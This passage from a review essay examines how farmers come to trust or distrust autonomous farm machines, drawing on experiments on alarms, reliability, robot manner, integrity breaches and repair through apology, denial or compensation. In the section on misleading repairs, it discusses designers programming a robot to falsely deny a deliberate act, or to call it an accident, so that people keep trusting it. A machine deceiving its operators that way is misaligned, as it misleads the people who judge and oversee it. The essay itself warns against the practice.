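This adjustment made participants more likely to miss exceptional errors. Across both experiments, 123 of the 140 participants missed the one at the end, a detection rate of 12%, compared with 54% for common errors. A person who has learned that it is safe not to look when the machine gives no alarm has no reason to look when it fails to warn of a deer.

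People trusted the detector less when it mostly missed deer than when it mostly gave false alarms, although they thought it was about equally reliable. Sanchez had predicted the opposite, because false alarms are more noticeable, and earlier studies had conflicting results. One possible reason is that a detector that misses deer gives people the extra work of watching for deer themselves. Those who had to do this also steered worse.

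The timing of errors also mattered. People who saw all of the machine's errors in the second half of the hour gave lower trust ratings at the end than those who saw the same number earlier or spread throughout. Recent errors may weigh more, but Sanchez acknowledges that late errors may also have lowered trust more because half an hour of perfect work had raised expectations. His design cannot separate the two explanations. Recent errors and raised expectations would often coincide on a farm too, since a planter that fails in the last week of the season has usually had several good weeks first.

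The older adults rated their trust higher than the students did, yet checked the alarms more often. Asking farmers whether they trust a machine may therefore be a poor way to find out how closely they watch it.

### What farm experience changed

Sanchez compared the farmers with the Atlanta students who, like the farmers, had experienced alarm system errors throughout the hour. The farmers checked alarms more often than the students did. Even when nearly all the errors were misses, and every alarm until the last few minutes was true, at least 70% of the farmers kept checking the alarms for the whole hour. Yet the two groups did not differ in their ratings of trust and reliability or in their total number of looks.

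He offers two explanations. Automated systems on farm vehicles seldom fail unless something has broken, so a farmer may take one error as a sign that the whole detector is damaged. A farmer also knows that a collision means repairs and lost days at harvest. Either would justify extra checking in a real combine, even though it wasted time in the simulation.

The comparison between farmers and students is weak evidence that farm experience caused the difference. The study had only 20 farmers, all men, who were older than the students and scored lower on three tests of mental ability. They also took part in a different place and used laptops instead of desktop screens. Professional experience doesn't always make people more cautious, either. Sanchez contrasts his result with an experiment by Riley, in which pilots were more likely than undergraduates to rely on faulty automation. Riley's explanation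 was that mistakes in his task had far less serious consequences than mistakes in a cockpit.

### The cause of an error and the manner of a machine

An operator may also care why a machine went wrong, and may more readily excuse a tractor that stops in thick dust than one that stops because of a bad algorithm. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, studied both kinds of error. Participants used an automated snowfall forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school. In one experiment, with 208 people, the forecasts went wrong because weather is hard to predict. In the other, with 163 people, they went wrong because the algorithm miscalculated.

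Short thought that people might forgive errors caused by the weather more readily than errors caused by the algorithm, but tested the two in separate experiments, which makes them hard to compare. The experiments showed more clearly that greater reliability raised trust, use of the forecast and the accuracy of people's decisions, though people still tended to use the more reliable forecasts less than they should have. Short also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised use.

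The size of an error mattered less than its effect on the decision. A school was to close if six inches of snow fell. If three inches were forecast and five fell, the school rightly stayed open. If four were forecast and six fell, the error was again two inches, but the school stayed open when it should have closed. A planter's depth gauge could be judged the same way, by whether its errors leave seed too shallow to come up well.

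People also respond to things unrelated to performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sent 80 undergraduates to search an outdoor area for coded cubes with a robotic dog controlled by a hidden researcher. The dog found the right cubes for some students and mostly failed for others. It also either followed the student around and did a little dance when the student found a useful cube, or kept its distance and did not react.

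The dog then recommended answers to nine visual puzzles, five of them wrong. Students who had searched with an attentive but incompetent dog followed its wrong answers about as often as students who had searched with a competent one, and rated their trust in its abilities about as high. Students whose incompetent dog had ignored them trusted it much less. The effect was clear in the ratings but only borderline in the puzzles, where the students also had nothing to lose by following bad advice.

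A tractor's maker can give its app a friendly manner. If farmers responded as these students did, cheerful progress messages could make a mediocre machine seem more dependable than it is. Manor and colleagues recommend attentive behaviour as a way to keep people's trust while a robot is still learning. With heavy machinery, that would be harmful if supervisors trusted the machine to do more than it could. None of the participants in Manor's study was a farmer, and Short does not describe hers as farmers either.

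### Trusting one function and not another

A driverless planter has to steer, notice obstacles, place seed at the right depth and report its own faults. Doing one of these well is weak evidence that it will do the others well. Steering along a stored line depends mostly on satellite positioning, while noticing a person in the crop depends on cameras and the software that interprets them. An operator could reasonably trust the steering for hours but hardly trust the obstacle detection at all.

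Bashiri and Mann (2015), in *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two automated functions separately in a tractor simulator at the University of Manitoba. They put 30 students in a real tractor cab facing a curved screen. All had driven tractors, for nearly eight years on average. Half steered by hand and half had automatic steering. Everyone also managed an air seeder, a machine that blows seed and fertiliser into the soil, and corrected its settings when they drifted. Each student did this for 12 minutes at each of five levels of computer help.

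| What the computer did | Average errors per driver | Average reaction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 2.04 |
| Highlighted the problem | 1.30 | 2.25 |
| Displayed a warning message | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Recommended an adjustment | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Made the adjustment itself | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Bashiri and Mann conclude that drivers made fewer errors as automation increased. Their averages support this only for the last step, when the computer took over the job and the reaction time recorded was the computer's. With partial help, drivers made almost twice as many errors as with none. Bashiri and Mann attribute this mainly to differences between individuals. A few error-prone drivers could distort the averages in so small a group, but this explains the result only partly, because every driver tried all five levels.

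The two functions also affected each other. When the computer displayed warning messages, drivers with automatic steering made 0.47 errors on average, compared with 1.8 for those steering by hand. Warnings seem more useful to someone with attention to spare, so an operator's opinion of the seeder's warnings could depend partly on how well the steering works. Bashiri and Mann measured performance and mental workload but not trust, so it is still an inference that drivers trust the two functions separately.

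### From steering assistance to an empty cab

Manufacturers say farmers build trust one function at a time. Lisa Jackson, who is responsible for user experience and design at CNH Industrial, the maker of New Holland and Case IH tractors, describes this process in the trade magazine *iVT International*. She writes that farmers adopted automatic steering because it reduced fatigue and the overlap between passes, even though the early systems were imperfect.

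The next step in her account is the turn at the headland, the strip at the end of the field. The operator first makes the turn while the system records it. The system then suggests improvements, and it turns by itself only after the operator has handed over the job. Software already chooses combine settings and switches individual spray nozzles on and off. When CNH tests driverless tractors with customers, the farmers' first instinct is to check the view from the front camera. Jackson takes this to mean that they cannot yet give up control completely.

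This account comes from a seller, CNH, which profits from every stage, and it gives no figures. Laboratory work makes parts of it plausible. Sanchez describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran an automatic pump or took over by hand. Most used the automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability. That would help explain why steering came first. Many farmers would admit that a satellite receiver can hold a straight line for 12 hours better than they can, but few would concede that a camera is better at noticing a child near a hedge.

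Building trust in stages also has a risk that Jackson does not discuss. Lee and Moray found that a failure after a period of good work reduced trust sharply, while a failure that followed other failures had little effect. A farmer who has had ten trouble-free years with automatic steering may therefore react strongly to a driverless tractor's first mistake. The farmer may just as easily trust the tractor's obstacle detection too much, because ten years of good steering are not evidence that it detects obstacles well. A software update can cause the same problem within a single function, since the farmer's experience is with the old version.

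Each stage of automation also removes a way of checking the machine. Automatic steering frees the driver's hands, but the driver still sees the field. During an automatic headland turn, the driver can still feel a lurch and grab the wheel. Once the cab is empty, nobody is aboard to do any of this, which may be why Quint Pottinger checked his driverless planter so often in its first days.

### What farmers expect of field robots

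In July and August 2019, 500 German farmers answered an online questionnaire about small autonomous field robots after watching a three-minute video on how they work. On a scale from 1 to 5, they expected the robots to be useful (an average of 4.07) and felt little anxiety about them (1.79). Their trust was moderate, at 3.27. They were slightly more inclined to believe that a robot would make the right decisions (3.40) than to act on those decisions (3.16). They strongly wanted to learn to use one properly (4.60), but on average they did not plan to use one soon (2.70).

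In a statistical model of the answers, expected usefulness had the strongest link with intention to use the robots (standardised coefficient 0.31), followed by the opinions of other people (0.21). The coefficient for trust was 0.13, so farmers who gave the same answers on everything else but differed by one standard deviation in trust differed, on average, by only about an eighth of a standard deviation in intention. This supports the view that trust is one of several influences on adoption.

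These answers reflect expectations, because such robots were barely on sale in 2019 and hardly any of the farmers could have judged one by its work. The questionnaire also measured trust as a belief in both the robot's reliability and its integrity, so the score of 3.27 cannot be divided between the two. The respondents were younger and ran larger farms than German farmers in general.

Rübcke von Veltheim, Clausen and Heise (2020), in *Autonomous Field Robots in Agriculture*, interviewed experts at nine machinery companies in Germany, seven established firms and two start-ups. One expert predicted that if a robot kept calling for help, "then the whole thing is over quickly". Another feared that farmers who depended heavily on the technology would feel they were no longer in charge. These were guesses about how customers would react, and the researchers say the results need testing among farmers.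 But the first prediction fits Zima's view that driverless tillage has to leave the operator free for long stretches.

### Trusting a machine too much

Operators check a machine less as it proves reliable, and up to a point they should. They overtrust it when they check less than its remaining faults require. This is hard for them to notice because nothing goes wrong until they miss a fault.

People use some judgement when they follow automated advice. In a laboratory study, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose manoeuvres with the help of a computer aid called Caskade. They followed its advice 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they caught some of its mistakes but fewer than half. The participants were not supervising farm machines, and a farmer who knows a field well might catch more. But the participants looked at each decision,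 which a farmer cannot do if the machine works while they sleep.

An operator can trust a machine too much and too little at the same time. Some of Sanchez's farmers kept checking alarms that were nearly always right, yet most of the 140 participants missed the one error they had no reason to expect. Telling them to "trust less" would not have helped, because they needed to move their checks, not just add more. One practical answer is to make a few checks at random times, including when everything seems fine. Operators have to accept that most of these checks will find nothing if they want to catch a rare fault.

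One benefit of automation is a lighter workload. *An Automated On The Go Unloading System Reduces Harvest Operator Stress*, hosted by the manufacturer Raven, reports that operators feel less stress when a system automates unloading grain from a moving combine. That job requires the operator to watch the unloading spout, the grain cart, the speed and the crop at once, within a few feet of a machine that can cost $1 million. But an operator with too little to do may stop paying attention.

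The Manitoba simulator study gives some evidence of this. Bashiri (2015), in *Effects of task automation on the mental workload and situation awareness*, also measured the drivers' situation awareness, meaning how well they knew what was going on around them. It rose as the computer gave more help with the seeder, because the drivers were still making the adjustments themselves. When the computer took over completely, workload fell by 18%, and situation awareness dropped back to about the same level as with no help.

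With full automation, the drivers made almost no errors but knew less about what was happening, which would matter if the computer failed. The experiment did not test how well a driver with poor awareness could take over, because the simulated computer made every adjustment itself. The drives were also short, and all the drivers sat in the cab. A farmer supervising from home might do worse, or might do better from being rested.

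High workload can leave a machine unwatched too. Short cites work by Ku and colleagues (2025) in which trust predicted people's reliance on automation less well when they were busy. A farmer who is repairing a baler while the tractor tills another field may ignore the phone for an hour, however little they trust the tractor. This looks like overtrust from outside, but the farmer needs fewer jobs at once, whereas someone who overestimates the tractor needs better information about it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, drawing on the case of Tesla cars, recommends standards for what users must understand about a system. Training to meet such standards would help the farmer who overestimates the tractor more than the one who is busy.

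### Losing touch with the field

To judge a planter's competence, an operator has to know the machine and also what a well-planted row looks like in a given soil after a given amount of rain. Farmers have traditionally learned much of this while driving. They notice a patch that stays wet, a change in how hard the tractor pulls, or weeds along one fence, usually without looking for them. They later use some of these observations to judge whether a job went well.

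Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of research on remotely operated ground robots, that a remote operator's awareness of the terrain depends entirely on what the robot sends back. They add that experienced operators can better predict how a robot will cope with the ground and can keep their bearings when feedback is limited, while novices rely heavily on explicit feedback and tend to be more cautious. The survey is not about farming, but experience matters there too. Today's farmers supervise driverless tractors after decades of driving ordinary ones, so a blurred picture of a wet corner may be enough to warn them. Someone who had only ever supervised might see nothing unusual in the same picture, and an on-screen explanation would help only as far as that person could judge whether it was true.

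Rübcke von Veltheim and colleagues note that Devitt lists the loss of farming skills among the worries that could put farmers off autonomous machines. Losing these skills could also make farmers worse at judging the machines they do buy. As a driverless tractor becomes more dependable, its operator visits the field less and gradually loses touch with what good work there looks like. The operator may then miss a slow decline in the tractor's work and keep trusting it as much as before. The Manitoba drives lasted only 12 minutes each, which is too short to test this, and it would be better to follow farmers over several seasons.

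The loss may be smaller than this suggests. Sensors record things no driver could, such as the depth of each row across a whole field, and a farmer who no longer has to drive can spend the time walking the crop. Automatic steering had already let drivers pay less attention to where they were going. If whoever refills Pottinger's planter also digs up a few seeds to measure their depth, the farm gets a check that does not depend on the planter's own readings.

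## Whether breaches of integrity do more damage than failures of competence

Devitt divides trust into competence and integrity, and predicts that operators will forgive a failure of competence more readily than a breach of integrity, which she calls an asymmetry. She says only that the charge for the farm's data may destroy the operator's trust, while the fruit picker stuck in mud may not.

Her two examples differ in more than honesty. Mud is a temporary problem with an obvious cause, and the operator can handle it with a few planks. Charging for data is a policy that the farmer cannot change and that will still apply next season. A fair comparison would match the two for cost and for how easily the farmer could prevent a repeat. Few growers would keep a picker that bruised a tenth of the crop for no reason anyone could find, however honest its maker. A company that overcharged a customer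 by $20 and then refunded the money would probably keep the customer.

"More damage" could also mean that trust falls further at first, that it takes longer to recover, or that the operator is more likely to stop using the machine. The experiments suggest that a breach of integrity can do more damage in one of these ways but not the others.

### Why one lie might count for more than one mistake

The usual explanation comes from research on how people judge each other. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) takes it from a 1979 theory by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. People assume that a skilled person can do a job well or badly, depending on effort and difficulty, while an unskilled person cannot do it well. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as only weak evidence against it.

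People weigh evidence about honesty differently from evidence about competence. They expect an honest person never to cheat, and a dishonest person to cheat or behave well depending on what there is to gain and who is watching. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character, but one honest act as only weak evidence of good character. A baseball player who hits a single home run gets a reputation for hitting them, despite later failures, while someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler after years of good behaviour. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments from the 1990s in which people gave more weight to good information than to bad when judging ability, and more weight to bad information when judging integrity.

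The part of this theory that concerns skill fits machines less well than people. An employer may excuse a good driver's bad day because the driver was tired or not trying, but those excuses don't apply to a planter. Its owner can still blame hard conditions, such as dust or wet soil, but a single failure in easy conditions may suggest that something is broken. Sanchez offered this as one reason why farmers in his combine simulator kept checking a detector's alarms long after the students had stopped. A single success is also weaker evidence of skill in a machine than in a person, because a tractor can cross an empty field without trouble even if it cannot detect a child.

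### How far one event should change a farmer's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument more exact. Suppose a farmer has watched a driverless planter do 20 jobs and 18 of them went well. The farmer's estimate that the next job will go well is 18/20, or 0.90. If that job fails, the record becomes 18 out of 21 and the estimate falls to 0.857. (The theorem gives these figures if the farmer's uncertainty about the planter's true success rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 18 and 2.)

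Now suppose the farmer is 95% sure that the planter's maker is honest, then discovers that the maker has done something that honest makers do 1% of the time and exploitative makers do 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 such makers, 950 would be honest, and 9.5 of those would do it on average. The other 50 would be exploitative, and 25 of those would do it. The probability that the maker is honest therefore falls from 95% to 9.5/(9.5 + 25), or about 28%.

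The 0.857 and 0.28 are not directly comparable, because the first is the chance that the planter's next job goes well and the second is the chance that the maker is honest. Even the exploitative maker in this example behaves well half the time, so the farmer's estimate that the maker will behave well on the next occasion falls less than the estimate that the maker is honest. The first falls from 0.97 to 0.63 and the second from 0.95 to 0.28. The fall to 0.63 is still far larger than the planter's fall from 0.90 to 0.857.

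The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Belief beforehand that the maker is honest | Honest makers who would do it | Exploitative makers who would do it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 50% | 0.07 |

The second row might describe an unexpected charge on a bill, which an honest company could easily make by mistake, so the farmer should remain fairly confident in the company. In the last two rows, the same act leaves a maker with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt but destroys the farmer's trust in a maker with a bad one.

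By the same calculation, a failure of competence can be just as damaging. Suppose a farmer is 95% sure that a tractor's obstacle detection is sound. If sound detectors miss a parked truck in clear daylight 1% of the time and faulty ones miss it 50% of the time, one miss reduces the farmer's confidence to 28%, even though nobody has been dishonest. The damage depends on whether the farmer sees the miss as ordinary bad luck, which slightly lowers their estimate of the tractor's average performance, or as a sign of a hidden defect. Dishonest acts usually look like signs of something hidden, but some mechanical failures do too.

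The planter needs nine good jobs in a row to get back to 0.90 (27 out of 30). The maker's recovery depends on how often an exploitative maker would go on misbehaving. If it would do so half the time, the farmer would return to the original 95% confidence in the maker after six occasions of good conduct, because each one nearly doubles the odds that the maker is honest. On these figures the maker recovers in fewer steps than the planter, but its recovery may take longer, because a planter may do nine jobs in a fortnight while a maker may have only one real chance a year to exploit a customer.

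An exploitative maker that knows its customers are watching will behave better than that. If it behaved well 95% of the time, against 99% for an honest maker, the farmer would need to see good conduct about 95 times. If it matched the honest maker's 99%, good conduct would not help the farmer tell them apart. This is the best argument that damage to integrity lasts. It also suggests that a farmer should look at how the maker behaved when cheating would have been profitable and it did not expect anyone to find out.

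### A job applicant accused of ignorance or fraud

Only experiments can show whether people revise their beliefs as they should under the theorem's assumptions. Kim and colleagues began with a pilot study in which 71 students watched a recorded interview with a woman applying for a senior job in tax accounting. The recruiter mentioned that her last employer had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. In one version, she was accused of doing so because she did not know the tax rules well enough, and in the other, of doing so deliberately. The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7 just before and just after hearing the accusation.

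| Rating | Fall after accusation of ignorance | Fall after accusation of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Her competence | 2.96 | 1.89 |
| Her integrity | 1.81 | 2.97 |
| Willingness to hire her | 2.02 | 2.84 |
| Responsibility they would give her | 1.52 | 1.81 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The accusation of fraud put students off hiring the candidate more than the accusation of incompetence did, as Devitt would predict, but it did no more to reduce their willingness to put themselves at risk. Kim and colleagues found that each accusation lowered both ratings but did not test whether one lowered them more than the other, so the pilot is at best suggestive evidence that breaches of integrity do more damage.

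The accusation about competence also damaged the students' opinion of integrity, and vice versa. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because the recording stopped at the accusation, leaving the students to wonder what else might come out. If operators react the same way, a tractor that ploughs a crooked line could make its owner doubt the maker's honesty as well as the tractor's steering.

In the main experiments, with 200 and 444 students, the applicant either apologised or denied the accusation. After her reply, the type of accusation mattered little. In the first experiment, students gave slightly more responsibility to the applicant accused of fraud. In the second, averaging over her replies, the type of accusation had no significant effect on whether they would hire her, take a risk on her or give her responsibility.

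These results are weaker than some summaries of the research suggest. Co-author Kurt Dirks says in an article from his university, WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, that trust is very difficult to repair once people attribute a breach to someone's integrity. This was true when the applicant admitted to unproven fraud and apologised, but not when she denied it. The students were also judging a stranger on hearsay, with no job to fill and no money at stake.

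### A robot that breaks its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati tested this question with a robot in 2019, in *I Don't Believe You*. They had 82 people, mostly students in their early twenties, play a shooting game on tablets against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players occasionally received a bonus, which they could use either to score extra points or to freeze their opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third of ten rounds, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but then broke that promise.

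For half the participants, Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button. For the others it cheered, "Yes! You're immobilized!" The act and its effect on the participant were the same, so only the apparent motive differed. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

In the next round, the participants got a bonus of their own. Of those whose robot had cheered, 45.0% used the bonus to freeze it, compared with 21.4% of those whose robot had claimed an accident. Those who retaliated usually earned fewer points, because freezing the robot earned about 58 on average and the other use of the bonus about 90.

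The gap disappeared over the next two chances each participant had to retaliate. The published percentages imply that participants then froze the cheering robot about 19% of the time and the supposedly clumsy one about 21%. Some may have felt that one act of revenge made them even. Echo had also used a bonus harmlessly just before their last chance, which may have reassured them.

The breach of integrity affected participants' behaviour only briefly, but it had a lasting effect on trust among those who had heard an apology. When they rated Echo after the game, they gave it 3.54 out of 7 if it had claimed an accident and 2.88 if it had cheered. Among those who had heard a denial, ratings did not differ significantly between the two cases.

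The cheering makes the result harder to interpret, because participants may have been punishing Echo for rudeness rather than untrustworthiness. Retaliation is also a poor measure of reliance. Participants could not choose whether to give Echo a task, which is the choice an operator faces with an autonomous tractor.

Some people also seem more forgiving than others. Twenty participants agreed afterwards that they had made a promise to Echo in return. Although Echo had already broken its own promise, 90% of them never froze it, compared with about half of the other participants. Sebo and colleagues suggest that those who made promises may simply be trusting people.

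### A mistake or a choice

Farm machines make choices that favour one goal at the expense of another. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested this kind of breach with 44 students, mostly Dutch. Each student walked through two simulated military missions behind a virtual guide that could detect explosives. The guide was a soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. In each mission the guide first avoided an explosive, then led the student close to one that went off without hurting anybody.

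In one mission, the guide later said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had taken the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
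| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the guide blamed its sensor, the students' opinion of its goodwill and honesty recovered almost completely. When it said it had put speed before their safety, their opinion of its goodwill fell further and their opinion of its integrity stayed low. This supports Devitt's idea that misaligned values do lasting harm. However, the guide had been candid about its choice, so the students mainly lost faith in its goodwill, or benevolence, which Devitt counts as part of integrity. A sprayer that kept working in a rising wind to finish before the rain could cause similar resentment, even if it recorded its reasons truthfully.

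Two other results suggest that competence is the more fragile part of trust. The explosion lowered ratings of ability about twice as much as it lowered the other ratings, and ability did not return to its starting level after either explanation. The students also liked the guide less when it had made a choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

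The students reacted to the robot much as they did to the soldier, but both guides were characters on a screen, which may have made them seem more alike than a real soldier and a real robot would. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference because, in earlier research, people tended to judge other people by their intentions and machines by their results. If that tendency holds on farms, a breach of integrity would matter less coming from a machine than from a person.

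*Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes an unsuccessful attempt to measure what people do after such breaches. In a virtual-reality maze, 75 people could follow or ignore a drone's advice about which way to go. So few followed it that the planned comparison between errors and choices was impossible. This is a difficulty for any experiment of this kind, because people must trust a machine before they can lose trust in it.

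Two more recent experiments separate trust in a robot's honesty and intentions (*moral trust*) from trust in its ability (*performance trust*). In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) found that breaches of integrity reduced moral trust more, while failures of competence affected performance trust. That supports the distinction but does not show that either loss is worse. To compare them, an experiment needs an outcome that both could affect, such as whether people would work with the robot again.

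*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its human partner down, either morally or through poor performance. Moral violations did more harm than poor performance did, both to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot in future. This is the most direct support for Devitt's prediction, although the experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they kept using a machine.

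### When incompetence did as much damage or more

An experiment with real money found no special effect of dishonesty. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2022 conference paper by Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 44 people aged 18 to 62 acted as bankers. Each began with $50 and could lend up to $13 per round to a partner, either a person or a humanoid robot. The partner ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money, then sent back some of the money.

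The partner let the banker down in the third and fourth of five rounds. Some partners ran into buildings and searched where there were no boxes, which was a failure of ability. Others collected plenty of boxes but returned less than they had promised, which was a breach of integrity. A third group mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings they could not share, which showed a lack of benevolence. The banker received the same return in every case, so the size of the financial loss could not explain any difference between the groups.

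Bankers lent less after being let down, but the reduction did not depend significantly on whether the partner had been incompetent or dishonest. Incompetence lowered ratings of the partner's ability the most, but dishonesty lowered ratings of the partner's integrity no more than incompetence did. After two failures of competence or two breaches of integrity, the partner performed well and paid as promised in the final round. All the ratings then rose, but none returned to its original level.

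The study divided 44 people among six versions of the game, so each version had only about seven. Alarcon and colleagues say the study was too small to detect some differences. The lack of a difference between dishonesty and incompetence in its results is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Larger studies from the same US Air Force research programme point more clearly against Devitt. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises work with 953 people online and 204 in person. In one online study, where all the partners were supposedly human, failures of ability lowered every rating more than breaches of integrity or benevolence did, including the ratings of integrity and benevolence themselves. They also had the strongest effect on the amounts people risked.

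The evidence from the programme on robots is less clear. Alarcon first reports that the type of violation made no difference to how much people risked in the in-person study, but later writes that failures of ability had the strongest influence on how much they risked. The comparisons between robots and people also conflict, since after a failure of ability the robot lost more trust than the human partner in person but less online.

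The game's design also makes incompetence more likely to appear the more damaging fault. Bankers could watch a clumsy partner run into walls, but they never learned how much a partner had earned, so a small payment could have meant either cheating or bad luck. As in the Bayesian example, an honest partner might have made the same payment, so it should not have changed bankers' minds very much.

This weakness makes the game more like a farm in one respect. A farmer can see a crooked row from the road but may never learn what a company does with the farm's records. Failures of competence could therefore damage trust across a whole industry more than breaches of integrity do, because farmers notice more of them, even if each discovered lie does more damage than each crooked row. None of the experiments measures how often people discover either kind of failure.

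### Apologies, denials, explanations and compensation

How much of the damage lasts depends partly on how the offender responds. Kim and colleagues predicted that an apology would work better than a denial after a failure of competence, because people readily believe that someone can improve. They expected a denial to work better after a breach of integrity, because an apology would admit guilt and confirm the bad character that people already suspected.

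The first experiment, in which nobody learned whether the accusation was true, largely supported this. Students rated their willingness to hire the applicant accused of fraud at 4.45 out of 7 if she denied it and 3.57 if she apologised. When she was accused of ignorance, they rated it at 4.56 if she apologised and 4.22 if she denied it. The pattern did not appear in their willingness to take a risk on her.

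In the second experiment, the students also read an official ruling on whether she was guilty. The ruling had the largest effect on their willingness to hire her, followed by whether her answer had matched it.

| Accusation and ruling | She had apologised | She had denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Fraud, guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Fraud, innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 |

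Students were almost as willing to hire an applicant who had apologised for proven fraud as one who had apologised for proven ignorance. This may not mean that the two failings do equal damage to trust, because the ruling used the word "malfeasance", or wrongdoing, even when the accusation was only ignorance. Some students may have concluded that the applicant was dishonest in both cases.

Robots gain less from denial. In Sebo's game, 60% of participants retaliated at their first chance when the robot had cheered and then denied pressing the button, compared with 30% when it had cheered and then apologised. The denial was absurd because the robot had just celebrated pressing the button. A driverless tractor's makers would often face the same problem, because its cameras and logs could show that a denial was false. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable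 than apology or compensation after both kinds of violation, and that generally trusting people responded better to apologies.

An explanation helps restore trust if the reason is acceptable. In Kox's study, blaming a weak sensor restored more trust than admitting to a deliberate risk. The sensor explanation also began by admitting failure, which made it partly an apology. Some students treated the sensor as separate from the guide, even when the guide was a robot with the sensor built in. A farmer might similarly blame a camera and keep trusting the tractor's software, which would be reasonable only if someone replaced the camera. Without an explanation, operators have to guess the cause and may suspect a motive.

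*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence, and found that compensation worked best. It increased trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort. On a farm, a manufacturer whose planter sets seed too shallow could pay for replanting, which would cover some of the farmer's loss as well as help repair the relationship.

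### When a successful repair misleads

A response can restore trust without making anyone more trustworthy. Sebo and colleagues, who study such responses, warn that a designer who followed the results mechanically might program a robot to deny a deliberate act or call it an accident. People would then misjudge what the robot can do and what it is for. If they found out, they might trust it even less than before.

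The temptation to lie is real because lying can do the guilty person little further harm. When the applicant in Kim's second experiment was guilty of fraud, students rated her integrity at 2.72 if she had falsely denied it and 2.63 if she had confessed. The lie made them less willing to hire her, but Kim and colleagues note that it did her almost no harm on most of their measures. They suggest that managers may need to reward honesty more or punish lying more heavily.

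The most tempting deception for a machine's maker is to describe a breach of integrity as a failure of competence. Suppose a company deliberately charges farmers for something it had promised free, then calls the charge a software error. In the Bayesian example, a farmer who accepts that one honest company in ten could make such an error would be 79% sure that the company is honest. A farmer who believes that only one in a hundred could would be 28% sure. The excuse helps the company only because people tend to treat the two faults differently.

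Repairing trust should therefore mean helping the operator judge the machine correctly, which sometimes means trusting it less. Kox and colleagues similarly describe a fall in trust after a malfunction as a useful adjustment. An apology is weak evidence of improvement because a careless company can write one as easily as a careful one. A corrected fault that the farmer can test, or a record that an outsider can inspect, is stronger evidence because a company with something to hide would find it harder to supply. Compensation falls in between because it costs the company money, but a rich company could keep paying for failures it had no intention of fixing.

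### Applying the results to farmers

None of these experiments was designed to study farmers. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, and they judged a job applicant, a toy-sized robot, a guide in a computer game or a partner in a maze. The longest relationship lasted about an hour. A farmer may have dealt with the same maker for 20 years, which could make one lapse easier to excuse or feel like a worse betrayal.

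In the robot experiments, the robot itself also appeared to cheat. On a farm, the company would usually be responsible for the breach, and the operator might still trust the tractor's steering while despising the people who sold it. Angry farmers may also keep using the machine. A farmer who resents a maker's restrictions on repairs, as some of John Deere's customers do, may have no other tractor ready for spring.

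A study on farms could avoid some of these problems without deceiving anyone. Researchers could show operators descriptions of incidents that differ only in whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate decision by the maker. The incidents would be matched for cost and for how easily the operator could prevent a repeat. Researchers could also compare machine logs from before and after real incidents to see how often operators checked the machine, how many hours they left it to work alone and whether they renewed the contract. Following the operators for at least two seasons would allow time for the kind of fading that Sebo saw within ten minutes of play.

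## Data and repair tools withheld from farmers

Devitt describes a breach of integrity in which the maker of a fruit-picking robot charges the grower to see the data the robot collects. She does not specify the data or the price, though both affect how much harm the charge does. If the data are counts of the fruit on each tree, the grower loses useful information but can still hire someone to count. Records of how often the gripper bruises apples would be harder to replace because nobody was in the row to watch, and without them the grower would lose a way to judge the robot.

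### What a connected machine records and who can read it

A large modern tractor may carry more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that each run or monitor one function. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition law, counted 6.3 million of them on 1.8 million pieces of Deere equipment in the United States in its *Amended Complaint* (2025) against John Deere. The units record data such as fault codes, temperatures and engine hours. A planter or combine also records fieldwork data, such as how much seed went into each row or how much grain came off each acre. A driverless machine records images from its cameras as well.

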